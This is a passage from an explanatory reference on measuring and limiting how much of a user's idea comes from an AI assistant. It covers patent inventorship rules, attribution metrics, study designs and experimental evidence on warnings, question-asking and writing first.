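Someone with a thought they can't express will usually reject versions that are close but wrong. They might turn down a version about lazy owners, then one about greedy owners, and accept one about owners who have run out of options. Such refusals are a sign that the idea was already the user's, because they consistently favor one idea by a standard the assistant didn't supply. A user who accepts the first version may have had the thought too, but has given no evidence of it.

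An idea can be the user's own even if the wording doesn't feel like theirs. Several of the writers in *TombWriter* separated ownership from voice, and one said that a story is "still yours, as it's your premise and they're your characters". Another didn't want to own the text at all when it sounded too obviously like AI. Someone embarrassed by the prose of a speech has a reason to rewrite it, but may still agree with what it says.

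### A test for one claim at a time

The resident can apply informed endorsement, with some understanding added, by taking the plan's claims singly:

1. Put the plan away. State the claim from memory, with a reason for it and the best reason against it.
2. Check who supplied the claim, and look at two serious alternatives, at least one of them from somewhere other than the assistant.
3. Name a fact that would lead you to change the claim or drop it.
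4. Keep the claim, change it, drop it, or decide that somebody else can settle it.

In the case of the leases, the resident remembers that short leases let founders try out a business cheaply, and that six months may be too short to repay the cost of fitting out a shop. The alternatives are a year's lease, which a shopkeeper suggests, and a rent that rises with takings. The resident would change the proposal if most new shops needed longer than six months to cover their costs. The shopkeeper says that hers did, so the resident settles on a year, with the option to leave after six months. Although the assistant raised the subject of leases, the resident can now explain the proposal and has revised it for a reason, and a different first suggestion might well have led to the same proposal.

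When asked for the best reason against the tax, however, the resident thinks of an owner who has advertised for two years without a reply, and drops the claim. People don't need to own every detail of a plan. The resident can't think of a reason to care which artists fill the windows, and leaves that choice to the art college. Guingrich and colleagues call something like this *delegation*, in which a person hands over a task but keeps the final say on what to believe.

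The test can mislead because people asked for a reason may make one up on the spot, and they can persuade themselves by arguing. That is why the first step also asks for a reason against the idea. Repeating the test a week later, with the alternatives in a different order, would catch some opinions that depended on how the question came up. Passing makes the leases the resident's own from now on, but it doesn't mean the resident came up with them.

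### Who conceived it: the patent test

Patent law grants exclusive rights to inventors, so it matters how an invention came about. American courts identify the inventor by *conception*, which means forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be definite enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could build the invention without extensive research or experimentation.

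The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which replaced its earlier advice on AI in November 2025, applies the same standard whether or not the inventor used AI. An AI system can't be an inventor, because a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only natural persons can. The office classes AI systems with laboratory equipment and research databases, as tools that may "provide services and generate ideas". It supports this with a line of cases going back to 1853, when the Supreme Court held in Samuel Morse's case that a person can get information from books or from conversation with experts and still be the inventor.

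The 2024 guidance borrowed a test for joint inventors, which requires, among other things, that each person contributed significantly to the invention. The new guidance keeps that test for cases with several people but drops it for one person working with AI, who must instead have conceived the invention. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, compare the change to referees enforcing the same rules with a different emphasis.

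Vague ideas tend to fail this standard. Under the guidance, conception requires "a specific, settled idea", not "just a general goal or research plan". Suppose the resident asks for a way to light the art in the shop windows without electricity, and the assistant designs a panel of layered prisms that carries daylight to the back of the display. The resident had a general goal but did not have the panel in mind when they typed the request, so the request alone can't count as conception.

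It is less clear whether the resident could become the inventor after the reply, by studying the design until they understand every layer. At that point they do have a definite idea of the complete invention. But if that were enough, anybody who read an AI's output carefully could become the inventor of what it describes. If it isn't enough, the panel may have no inventor, and then nobody can patent it. The guidance doesn't settle this, because it describes AI as a tool of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention," which assumes there is one.

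Lawyers read the guidance differently. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI Assisted Inventions* suggests that recognizing and pursuing a valuable output may now be enough for inventorship. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI Assisted Inventorship Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance* describes the guidance as unclear about people who did little more than enter a prompt, and treats whether they then selected, tested or altered the result as relevant. Rich and Borella expect challengers in court to ask whether the human had a definite idea or only a goal that the AI met. They advise inventors to write down or sketch their specific vision before using an AI tool, and to keep the prompts, replies and a record of later changes.

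The courts may not follow the patent office's guidance. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a news report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, notes that the guidance doesn't bind judges and that they had yet to rule on its approach. The firm contrasts two prompts. Giving an AI genetic data from patients with a particular cancer, and telling it to find genes that meet stated conditions, helps to show that the AI was carrying out a person's instructions. Asking it to find every possible treatment in a mass of cancer data doesn't, so the person would have to show creative selection or testing afterwards. A patent consists of numbered claims, each describing something it protects, and the firm warns that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent.

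Conception is close to a combination of origin and understanding, but it requires a level of detail that few everyday ideas would meet. Endorsement is irrelevant, so the resident doesn't become the prism panel's inventor by loving it. The rule suits a patent system, which grants monopolies, but it would be a strange way to decide what people believe or stand for, since the minister's promise about free buses is hers even though she conceived no part of it.

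## How to measure the assistant's share

The patent lawyers' advice to write down what you have in mind before using an AI tool is also useful for measuring how much of an idea came from an assistant. Once the resident has read the plan for the empty shops, a researcher can no longer find out what they thought about leases beforehand. Because "Whose idea is it?" combines five questions, the researcher also needs several measures rather than a single number, including measures of both the text and the person.

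### A record made before the assistant replies

The seed idea alone records too little of what the resident thinks. For each issue a plan might raise, the resident should say what they think and how strongly, or say that they are undecided and which options they would rule out. "I have never thought about it" should be a separate answer. The questions should also cover issues the assistant is unlikely to mention, to avoid giving away the purpose of the study. The study should ask the important questions in two different wordings, because a view that changes with the wording isn't settled.

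Röttger and colleagues took a fairly full record before the model wrote anything, but a rating like theirs can still hide indecision, because a score of 50 out of 100 could come from someone torn between two good arguments or from someone with no opinion.

In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They did so on about 33 percent of trials when the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3 percent when it agreed. Since people rarely changed their answers when the AI agreed, nearly all the changes after a disagreement were probably responses to the AI. The researchers could calculate these figures only because they had recorded people's answers before showing them the AI's.

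Asking users to record their views beforehand can create or harden those views, which is why Jakesch and colleagues didn't do it. One remedy is to ask weeks earlier, as in the second experiment in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Another is to have a randomly chosen group skip the questions. If that group ends up with much the same views as everyone else, the questions probably had little effect.

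### Counting claims

With the record in hand, a researcher can put every claim in the plan into one of three groups:

| Relation to the resident's record | Claims | Share of the plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated or implied | 1 and 2 | 20% |
| Added, without conflict | 3 to 9 | 70% |
| Conflicting | 10 | 10% |

The earlier count of eight added claims in ten combined the last two rows. Separating them requires the record, because the resident never mentioned taxes to the assistant.

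These percentages depend on how we divide the plan into claims. If we split claim 3 into "offer short leases" and "make them six months", the plan has eleven claims and the resident's share falls to 18 percent, although the text is the same. Researchers should therefore fix the rules for splitting in advance and have two people apply them independently. The count also treats every claim as equally important. To correct for that, the resident could divide 100 points among the claims before learning who supplied each one. If they gave 10 points to claim 1 and 40 to claim 2, their share would be 50 percent.

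The assistant's share is harder to measure in long conversations, because users add requirements in reaction to what the assistant has written. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for this called CoTrace, which uses a language model to break a conversation into goals and then into requirements small enough to check, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". The model then identifies who introduced or revised each requirement and estimates which earlier remarks influenced it.

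In 638 real conversations, users did 75 to 89 percent of the work of shaping goals, depending on the kind of task. But the assistant's share grew as the goals became more specific. Assistants introduced 33 percent of the individual requirements in writing tasks and 47 percent in data analysis. In a simulation where one model played the user and another the assistant, the assistant's share of requirements rose from 31 to 70 percent when the simulated user could be vague. Real users might respond differently to an assistant that adds so many requirements.

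CoTrace also detects influence that a simple count would miss. Kim, Mindel and colleagues sampled 30 requirements that users had introduced under some influence from the assistant, and classed 60 percent as reactions to something it had produced. If the resident read the plan and replied, "the officer should speak to the landlords' association first", a simple count would credit the condition entirely to them.

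Counting words is easier than counting claims but less informative. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) attributes a run of words in the final text to the AI only if it appears in the AI's output and not in the prompt that produced that output. This avoids crediting the AI with phrases it copied from the user. A second version compares meanings to catch close paraphrases. Even so, a resident who thoroughly rewrote the argument for the tax could lower the assistant's measured share while keeping the tax.

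Even an accurate count of the assistant's share doesn't settle what to do about it. Kim, Mindel and colleagues had two graduate students act as teaching assistants and use CoTrace to review how students had worked with a language model on an assignment. The two saw broadly the same pattern of use, but one gave a student 0 while the other kept that student's original mark of 100.

### When a model does the checking

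Labelling thousands of claims by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether such judges notice small changes of meaning. Kaliutau took 80 short passages and changed one commitment in each, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models then judged whether the altered passage kept the meaning of the original, under three conditions:

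1. The passage was otherwise unchanged.
2. Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the four judges, had reworded everything except the altered sentence, which stayed exactly the same.
3. The judge saw the same reworded passage, but with a checklist.

The checklist told the judge to examine each factual statement, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim. It also said to reject a passage that changed any of these, even if the gist was the same. Every approval in this table is a mistake:

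| Judge | Change alone | Change inside a rewrite | Rewrite, with checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Among passages with a usable verdict in both conditions, rewriting raised mistaken approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, and the checklist cut them by 24 to 76 points. Some verdicts were missing, but every effect would keep its direction whatever those verdicts had been.

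The judges seem to have paid more attention to the overall message once the wording had changed throughout. DeepSeek rejected changing "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" to "We always mistake familiarity for understanding" when that was the only edit, but approved the same sentence inside the rewrite, explaining that the "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" did not alter the overall meaning. So the problem in that case was the standard DeepSeek applied, which a checklist can correct.

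It is less clear how many faithful rewrites the checklist would reject. The only faithful versions in the test were the original with a heading added, so a judge that rejected every reworded passage would have looked perfect. A review of 24 of the rewrites also found a possible further shift in meaning in 20, and some judges may have rejected a passage for that reason. A researcher who uses a model to count claims should give it the checklist, include some rewrites that people have confirmed as faithful, and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

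### Counting bits

A different approach is to ask how much easier the seed makes it to predict the text. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token. The *self-information* of a text *y* is high when the text is improbable:

I(*y*) = −log₂ P(*y*)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the *bit*, and each extra bit means that the text is half as probable. I(*y* | *x*) is the same quantity when the model has also seen the user's input *x*. The user's share is the proportion of the bits that the input removes:

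share = I(*x*; *y*) / I(*y*), where I(*x*; *y*) = I(*y*) − I(*y* | *x*)

Suppose a text takes 400 bits to encode without the seed and 300 with it. The seed then accounts for (400 − 300) / 400, or 25 percent, of the bits.

Xie and colleagues tested the measure on news articles, poems and abstracts that models had written from a full draft, a summary, a title or just a subject. The scores decreased in that order. When people compared 1,500 pairs of texts, they judged the higher-scoring text to contain more human contribution in 96 percent of cases. But the scores in every pair differed by more than 0.1, which left out the hardest comparisons.

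The measure doesn't need anyone to decide what counts as a claim, but it doesn't account for importance. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) shows that the score is an average over the parts of a text, weighted by their bits. Rare strings therefore count the most. Suppose the resident's prompt includes a long random reference number and the assistant copies it into the plan. If the number takes 100 bits without the prompt and 5 with it, the resident's share rises 14 points to (500 − 305) / 500, or 39 percent, even though the number has no bearing on the shops.

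Conversely, a single "not" can overturn a proposal while adding only a few bits. If the resident had typed "I don't want a vacancy tax", the words "vacancy tax" would probably have become easier to predict, and the resident could then have received credit for a tax they had ruled out.

Amin and colleagues tested the problem by giving seven models only a headline and eight random codes to include in an article. The resulting articles scored 13 to 27 points higher on average than articles written without the codes. With one model, they even scored higher than articles written from a summary of the key ideas. One set of articles averaged 85 percent human when the evaluator saw the full prompt, but 15 percent when the codes were removed from the prompt it saw.

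A transcript also can't show where the prompt came from. The resident's true share could be 25 percent if they wrote the seed themselves, or zero if they pasted it from another assistant, so any single estimate will be off by at least 12.5 points in one of those cases. A record of how the user wrote the prompt can fix this, but a better language model can't. Xie and colleagues themselves warn against equating this kind of contribution with creativity or originality.

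*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) scores the facts in a document rather than the user's wording. The method extracts the facts from a finished document and has a model rebuild the document from them. It then removes facts until the rebuilt version is no more surprising than one the model writes from the task description alone. The score is the fraction of facts removed. The median score was 0.7 for human news articles and 0 for articles by the same model. Translating the human articles into German or Korean and back made little difference to their results.

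This method is a good way to find content that a model wouldn't have produced unprompted, and it doesn't need the prompt. But it measures how unusual an idea is, which doesn't show whether the idea belongs to the user. A resident who had thought of short leases years ago would get little credit for them, because models suggest short leases too.

### The same seed, two assistants

All these measures describe the text. To find out how far people's own views follow it, a researcher can use a *crossed design*, which gives the same seeds to assistants with different inclinations. For example, one assistant might tend to favour independent shops and the other chains. Both assistants expand every seed, but each user sees only one of the two plans, chosen at random. Another randomly chosen group develops its seeds without an assistant.

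Both assisted groups get a finished plan, so a difference between them must come from what the plans say rather than from having help. The unaided group shows roughly where people would have ended up by themselves. The social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues came close to this design, but its assistants continued whatever each writer was typing, so there was no pair of finished texts from the same seed to compare.

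A simple *pull index* can then express how much of the difference between the texts carries over to the users. The index is this reference's own illustration and not an established measure:

pull = difference between users' later statements / difference between the assistants' texts

Suppose raters score each text, without knowing its source, from 0 (strongly favours chains) to 100 (strongly favours independents). The two assistants' texts average 80 and 40. A week later, users write down what they now think, without the plan or an assistant, and their statements average 62 and 54. The pull is (62 − 54) / (80 − 40) = 8/40 = 0.20. A pull of 0 would mean that it made no difference which assistant people had, and a pull of 1 would mean that their statements differed as much as the assistants' texts did. The pull would be negative if people tended to react against what they read.

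The index should be reported with the unaided group's average, because the same pull of 0.20 can reflect different effects. If that average is 55, the assistant that favours independents moved people by 7 points and the other by only 1. If it is 50, both groups moved towards independents, perhaps because any careful plan makes local shops look appealing.

An index of 0.20 could also mean either that every user moved a little or that one in five adopted the assistant's position completely. The index is unreliable when the assistants barely differ. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the 8-point difference is about 4 points, so the index could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30. If the texts had scored 62 and 58, the same 4 points would be an error of 1.0 in the index, which is too large for the result to be useful.

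We also can't tell from the pull index whether a good argument or an unnoticed default influenced the user. To find out, we need to know what users noticed, what they remember and what they would keep.

### Planted departures

To test what users notice, a researcher can replace one harmless claim in a plan with a claim that contradicts the user's record. For example, a user who recorded an objection to vacancy taxes might get a plan that includes such a tax. Objecting to the planted claim counts as a *hit*, and objecting to a claim that agrees with the user's record counts as a *false alarm*.

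*Signal detection theory* combines the two rates to show how well people tell one kind of item from another. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out how to do this for several common kinds of test. For a yes-or-no judgment, the usual measure is *d-prime*:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0. With 60 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. People who couldn't tell the planted claims from the others would have a d′ of 0.

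Counting hits alone would reward people for objecting to everything. A group with 80 percent hits and 24 percent false alarms also has a d′ of about 1.5, so it objects more readily but is no better at recognizing departures. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes this problem in research on Bad News, a game meant to help people recognize fake news. A reanalysis found that, in all but two cases, players became more inclined to call news false without getting better at telling false news from true. A warning label on an assistant's plan could have the same effect.

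A second number, *c*, measures this readiness to object. It is half the sum of the two z values with the sign reversed, which gives 0.51 for the more reluctant group and about −0.07 for the other. *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, which tested people's memory for false statements after five days, reports both *d′* and *c* for this reason.

A rate of exactly zero has no finite z value, so it needs an adjustment, usually adding half a case to each count before calculating the rates. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, for example, 32 people in Singapore immediately reported 27 of 160 swapped faces and raised no false alarms.

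The timing of the question matters too. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people reported 19 percent of the altered choices immediately, and 61 percent when later reports were included. As Grassi and colleagues point out, noticing a change and reporting it are separate steps. A study should therefore record what users object to or edit without prompting, and only then ask them to mark anything in the plan that isn't what they think.

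### Remembering the source

A delayed source test measures whether people know which claims were theirs. The chatbot experiment by Zindulka and colleagues is a good model, including the way it separates remembering from lucky guessing. The main improvement would be to reword each claim neutrally, so that people can't infer from its style who had the idea.

Signal detection is useful here as well. We can treat "I came up with this" as a hit when the idea was the person's own and as a false alarm when it was the chatbot's. Applying this to Zindulka and colleagues' results gives:

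| Who wrote the sentence | Claimed their own idea | Claimed the chatbot's idea | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant | 92.4% | 62.3% | 1.1 |
| Chatbot | 64.0% | 20.7% | 1.2 |

By this measure, people could tell their own ideas from the chatbot's about equally well in both cases. Writing the sentence themselves mainly made them more willing to claim any idea. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but it suggests that the 62 percent comes largely from a shift in how people guess or judge. A researcher who looked only at that figure would blame worse memory instead.

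### Telling people and asking again

A study can also measure informed endorsement. After users have approved a plan, the researcher shows them which claims the assistant supplied, along with serious alternatives in random order, and asks them to keep, change or drop each claim. Informed endorsement is the share of approved claims that users keep.

Kim, Mindel and colleagues came close to this with ten people who had planned a trip with an assistant. The participants rated both sides' contributions, looked at a CoTrace analysis of the conversation and rated them again. On a five-point scale, they lowered the rating of their own part in carrying out the work by 1.8 points on average. Their ratings of their part in shaping the goals changed by an average of one point, some up and others down. One participant agreed with the finished plan but admitted that they "didn't necessarily make the micro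 decisions". The participants may have adjusted their answers to match the numbers on the screen, and the researchers didn't ask whether they would now plan the trip differently.

People also change their minds just because they look at something twice. A comparison group should therefore review the plan for the same length of time without learning the source of each claim or seeing alternatives. If that group keeps seven of the assistant's eight claims and the informed group keeps five, the information accounts for only two of the three claims the informed group gave up.

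Using the assistant may have changed people's standards, so the researcher should also compare their answers with what they originally recorded. A user who says they endorse the opposite of what they recorded should at least be able to say what changed their mind.

### One study that combines them

These measures fit into a single study of about 600 people who each have a vague idea for improving their town:

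1. Three weeks before the main session, participants record their views on 20 local issues, including what they are undecided about and what they would rule out. A random fifth skip this step.
2. At the main session, each person types a seed idea of one or two sentences into the study's own editor, which records how they wrote it.
3. Chance assigns 200 people to each of two differently inclined assistants and 200 to work alone for the same length of time.
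4. In half of the assisted plans whose users made a record, one claim contradicts it. Users read the plan, edit it and approve a final version.
5. Raters count the claims in each plan, with help from a model that has the checklist.
6. A week later, everyone writes down their current view without help and answers the original questions again, with "still undecided" as an option. People who had an assistant also mark what they disagree with in the plan and take the source test.
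7. Half of the assisted users learn who supplied each claim and see alternatives, while the others simply review the plan. Both groups decide what to keep. The unaided group considers the same alternatives.
8. The researchers debrief everyone.

The planted claims should be left out of the pull index because they come from the researchers, not the assistant. They should concern matters nobody has to act on that week, since some people will believe them until the debriefing. Anyone who drops out early should get the debriefing immediately.

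When debriefing participants, the researchers should show each person the exact claim they planted and the recorded view it contradicted. A general statement that "some of the text was inaccurate" isn't enough. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2022) reports an experiment with 439 people in which misinformation no longer had an effect after a debriefing that explicitly named and described it. This debriefing worked better than a typical one, and people also had a better experience of it.

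What counts as replacement depends on what the person thought at the start and on what the unaided group did:

| Result after a week | What it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Assisted users give up a recorded view for the assistant's more often than unaided users do | Replacement of a view they held |
| Undecided users reach different conclusions with different assistants, and the unaided group reaches conclusions too | Replacement of a view that some would have reached |
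| Undecided users adopt the assistant's view, while the unaided group stays undecided | A new view, but little or no replacement |
| Recorded views stay the same, and assisted users give better reasons for them or settle more questions within the limits they set | Help |

Replacement can also help a user if the assistant gave them a good reason to change their mind, and informed endorsement is the best evidence of that. Suppose 100 assisted users and 100 unaided users had each recorded an objection to the vacancy tax. A week later, 30 of the assisted users support it, compared with 10 of the unaided users. Once everyone has seen the alternatives and the assisted users have learned where the idea of the tax came from, the figures are 18 and 10. The assistant's effect has fallen from 20 people to 8, so most of the replacement did not have the users' informed endorsement.

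## How to limit the assistant's share

An assistant may be able to win people over to a tax they objected to a month earlier, and the simplest remedy is to warn them of this. Two teams tested such warnings with writing assistants and found that they made no measurable difference. Other remedies change the text the model produces or the steps a user takes to get it. Some of these have good evidence, but most take more of the user's time.

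### Warnings

In the second experiment in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, some people writing about topics such as fracking learned beforehand that the assistant was biased, and others learned it right after they finished. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, told Dolan that the team had expected the warning to work, because most people in the first experiment hadn't recognized the bias and similar warnings had worked against misinformation. But the debriefing that removed the effect of misinformation in Greenspan and Loftus's experiment identified the exact false claim, so people knew what to disregard. Writers who hear that an assistant favored one side on fracking don't learn which of their current reasons to give up, and some of those reasons may be good.

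Röttger and colleagues tested a different kind of warning with 669 writers. They repeated the task from their main experiment, but most writers had to dismiss a pop-up message before editing the model's paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. One version said that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, the effects that earlier writers had liked least. Another mentioned the effects they had liked most, clearer and more relevant writing, and a third mentioned all four. None of the messages reliably changed how often writers edited the model's paragraphs or preferred its version to their own. Writers who saw no message edited 23.1 percent of the model's paragraphs and preferred its version 57.8 percent of the time.

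Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably isn't why writers prefer the model's text. That conclusion may hold only for ignorance about AI in general, because a writer can accept that AI tends to exaggerate and still not notice that a particular paragraph has changed "probably" to "clearly".

Warnings can help when people have something to check against. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI helped them but repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. In the first experiment, stressing how often the AI was wrong made people less likely to follow its mistakes, and less likely to repeat them when they later worked alone. In the second, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced how much of the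 AI's bias people picked up. But in the third, people who were warned and had the AI's help still made more errors than people who had no AI.

Those participants could settle any doubt by looking at the cells, but a writer who doubts a sentence about fracking has no such test. Whether the resident has one depends on the claim. Nothing on the page shows whether six-month leases are a good idea, but the resident could check the vacancy tax in seconds against a note saying "don't punish owners who can't find tenants." A warning that sends the resident back to that note should work better than a general warning about AI, though none of these experiments compared the two.

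### Choosing a less distorted text

Röttger and colleagues also tried to change the model's paragraphs, focusing on apparent extremity because the effect there was large and writers disliked it. Another 769 writers each received three paragraphs based on their own bullet points, and 2,543 readers rated the paragraphs.

For one paragraph, the model had only its usual instructions, and it made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did. For another, it also had 113 words explaining that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and telling it not to distort the writer's stance. The effect was then 6.2 points. The difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, most of the distortion remained.

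The third paragraph came from a more elaborate procedure. It used two reward models, trained on readers' ratings from the main experiment:

1. The assistant's model writes ten candidate paragraphs.
2. The first reward model predicts where readers would place each candidate on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly in favour).
3. The second reward model sees only the writer's bullet points, and predicts where readers would place a paragraph the writer had written alone.
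4. The software picks the candidate that comes closest to being as extreme as the writer's own paragraph.

It measures extremity as distance from the midpoint of the scale:

gap = |candidate's predicted score − 50| − |writer's predicted score − 50|

The software gives each candidate a penalty, which is the size of the gap multiplied by 0.688 if the candidate is too extreme or by 0.448 if it is too mild, and picks the candidate with the lowest penalty. The two weights are the shares of earlier writers who objected to each kind of distortion. Suppose the writer's bullet points predict a score of 70. A candidate at 85 has a gap of 15 and a penalty of 10.3, one at 60 has a gap of −10 and a penalty of 4.5, and one at 74 has a gap of 4 and a penalty of 2.8, so the software picks the one at 74. The formula ignores which side a candidate takes, so a paragraph at 30 would count as a perfect match,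 but a model given the writer's reasons will seldom argue against them.

This procedure cut the extra extremity by 54.6 percent, to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the model's paragraph to their own only 48.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.9 percent under the usual instructions. The procedure also reduced some effects that writers liked, shrinking the gains in apparent confidence by 27.3 percent, clarity by 26.9 percent and apparent knowledge by 16.7 percent.

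The wanted and unwanted changes moved together because readers' impressions are correlated. Writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). The procedure weakened an impression more when it was more closely tied to extremity. For example, "The council must act now" is clearer than "the council might perhaps consider acting", but it also sounds surer and more extreme, so software that picks the milder candidate will often pick the less clear one.

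Röttger and colleagues suspect that this conflict will be hard to resolve fully. I think it is too early to say, because a correlation of 0.52 leaves room for plenty of paragraphs that are both clear and moderate, and the procedure scored only stance and did not search for them. A natural next test would score clarity as well. The fall in preference also has a benefit, since writers who keep their own paragraph avoid the distortion altogether. But developers have little reason to offer an assistant that people like less.

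The procedure requires no effort from the user, but it wouldn't help the resident much. The second reward model relies on reasons, and the line about empty shops contains none. The procedure also controls only how firmly a text is argued, so a mildly worded plan could still include the tax.

### Writing first

Writing one's own view first has some of the best evidence among changes to how people use an assistant. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to think of points supporting a claim, for example that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to save three ideas of their own first. Those who began alone had final ideas that overlapped less with the model's, though some of that difference was automatic because they had saved three ideas before seeing any of the model's. They rated their ownership at 5.0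 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.0 in the other group, and gave the AI less of the credit. They also took about two and a quarter minutes (24 percent) longer.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, ran a larger test with 393 people. Participants read documents that differed in relevance, reliability and point of view, then wrote an essay defending a decision on a civic question. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, with a chatbot available for some, all or none of that time. These are the average essay scores, which depended mainly on the number of valid arguments:

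| When the chatbot was available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to do better. No single comparison in that column was statistically significant, but the reversal between the columns was clear. Counting the arguments that didn't overlap with those from the chatbot helps explain the reversal. Among people who started alone, those with 30 minutes had about two more of these arguments than those with 10. Among people who had the chatbot from the start, the extra 20 minutes added almost none. This is some of the most direct evidence that an early answer can replace ideas people would otherwise have reached, because the second group had time to find more and didn't.

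Among people given 30 minutes to write, those who had the chatbot for the last ten minutes wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Someone who has already worked out a position can use an assistant to find its flaws.

Research on reading suggests that order has a similar effect. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of product reviews influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Starting alone also had better results in Kosmyna and colleagues' small final session, at least for remembering topics.

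The resident could spend ten minutes writing down two or three proposals, a reason for each, and anything the plan must not do. These notes would give the assistant more to work from, and Röttger and colleagues found that models distorted people's views less when given a full paragraph. The notes would also give the resident something to compare the plan with. But the resident may become attached to whatever they write first. If the council's deadline is in ten minutes, the left-hand column of the table matters most.

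### Questions before the draft

An assistant can also ask about the gaps before filling them. *Partnering with Generative AI* compared several ways of helping 486 people find new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Experts from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas, and participants rated their own sense of ownership and the mental effort:

| What the model did | Quality | Ownership (1–7) | Effort (0–100) |
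| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked questions | 2.96 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Made suggestions | 2.78 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Chatted as usual | 2.70 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Nothing (no model) | 2.68 | 6.11 | 57 |

Answering the model's questions improved people's ideas and preserved most of their feeling of ownership, but they reported about as much effort as people who had no model. Their ideas also varied more from person to person than the ideas the model rewrote. A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, confirmed the main advantages of questions over a single rewrite.

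The ownership ratings may be slightly too high, because this version of the model also supplied facts and analogies. One participant, who had proposed using car cameras for video calls, learned from the model that the cameras work in low light and infrared. That fact gave the participant the idea of turning the proposal into a security system.

Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, each with three firm requirements. For example, a participant might need a smart lock installed within a week. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. Two of the three replies each person received broke one requirement. A reply might recommend a lock that the person could install themselves but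 that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a reply that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt the assistant better matched what they wanted. They were worst at catching mistakes on the subjects they had answered questions about. They accepted 60 percent of replies with a mistake on those subjects, compared with 43 percent when the mistake was elsewhere, and named the mistake 23 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent.

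Some of this acceptance was reasonable. Replies that followed questions matched people's stated preferences, while the other replies used randomly chosen options, so people who had answered questions had less to object to. The experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of a better reply. But good questions usually lead to better replies, so users will encounter the two together outside the laboratory as well.

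Suppose the assistant asks the resident whether the council should use incentives or pressure with owners, and the resident chooses incentives. The assistant then writes a plan that offers owners several incentives but also taxes those who still haven't found a tenant after a year. The resident may read the paragraph about owners less closely because they recognize their own answer in it.

A better question would be, "Is there anything this plan must not do?" *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. The resident may think it too obvious to mention that unlucky owners don't deserve to pay more. An open question about limits could bring this out without suggesting a solution, whereas asking "grants or short leases?" would suggest two.

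The assistant should ask about the choices that would change the plan most, not about all seven of the gaps it filled. One or two questions are probably enough. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), which used software tasks and simulated users, results often stopped improving or got worse as the number of questions rose.

### Several plans instead of one

If the resident can't answer a question, the assistant can offer alternatives, such as a plan led by the council, one led by the owners and one led by local residents. The resident can then see that there is a choice to make about who leads.

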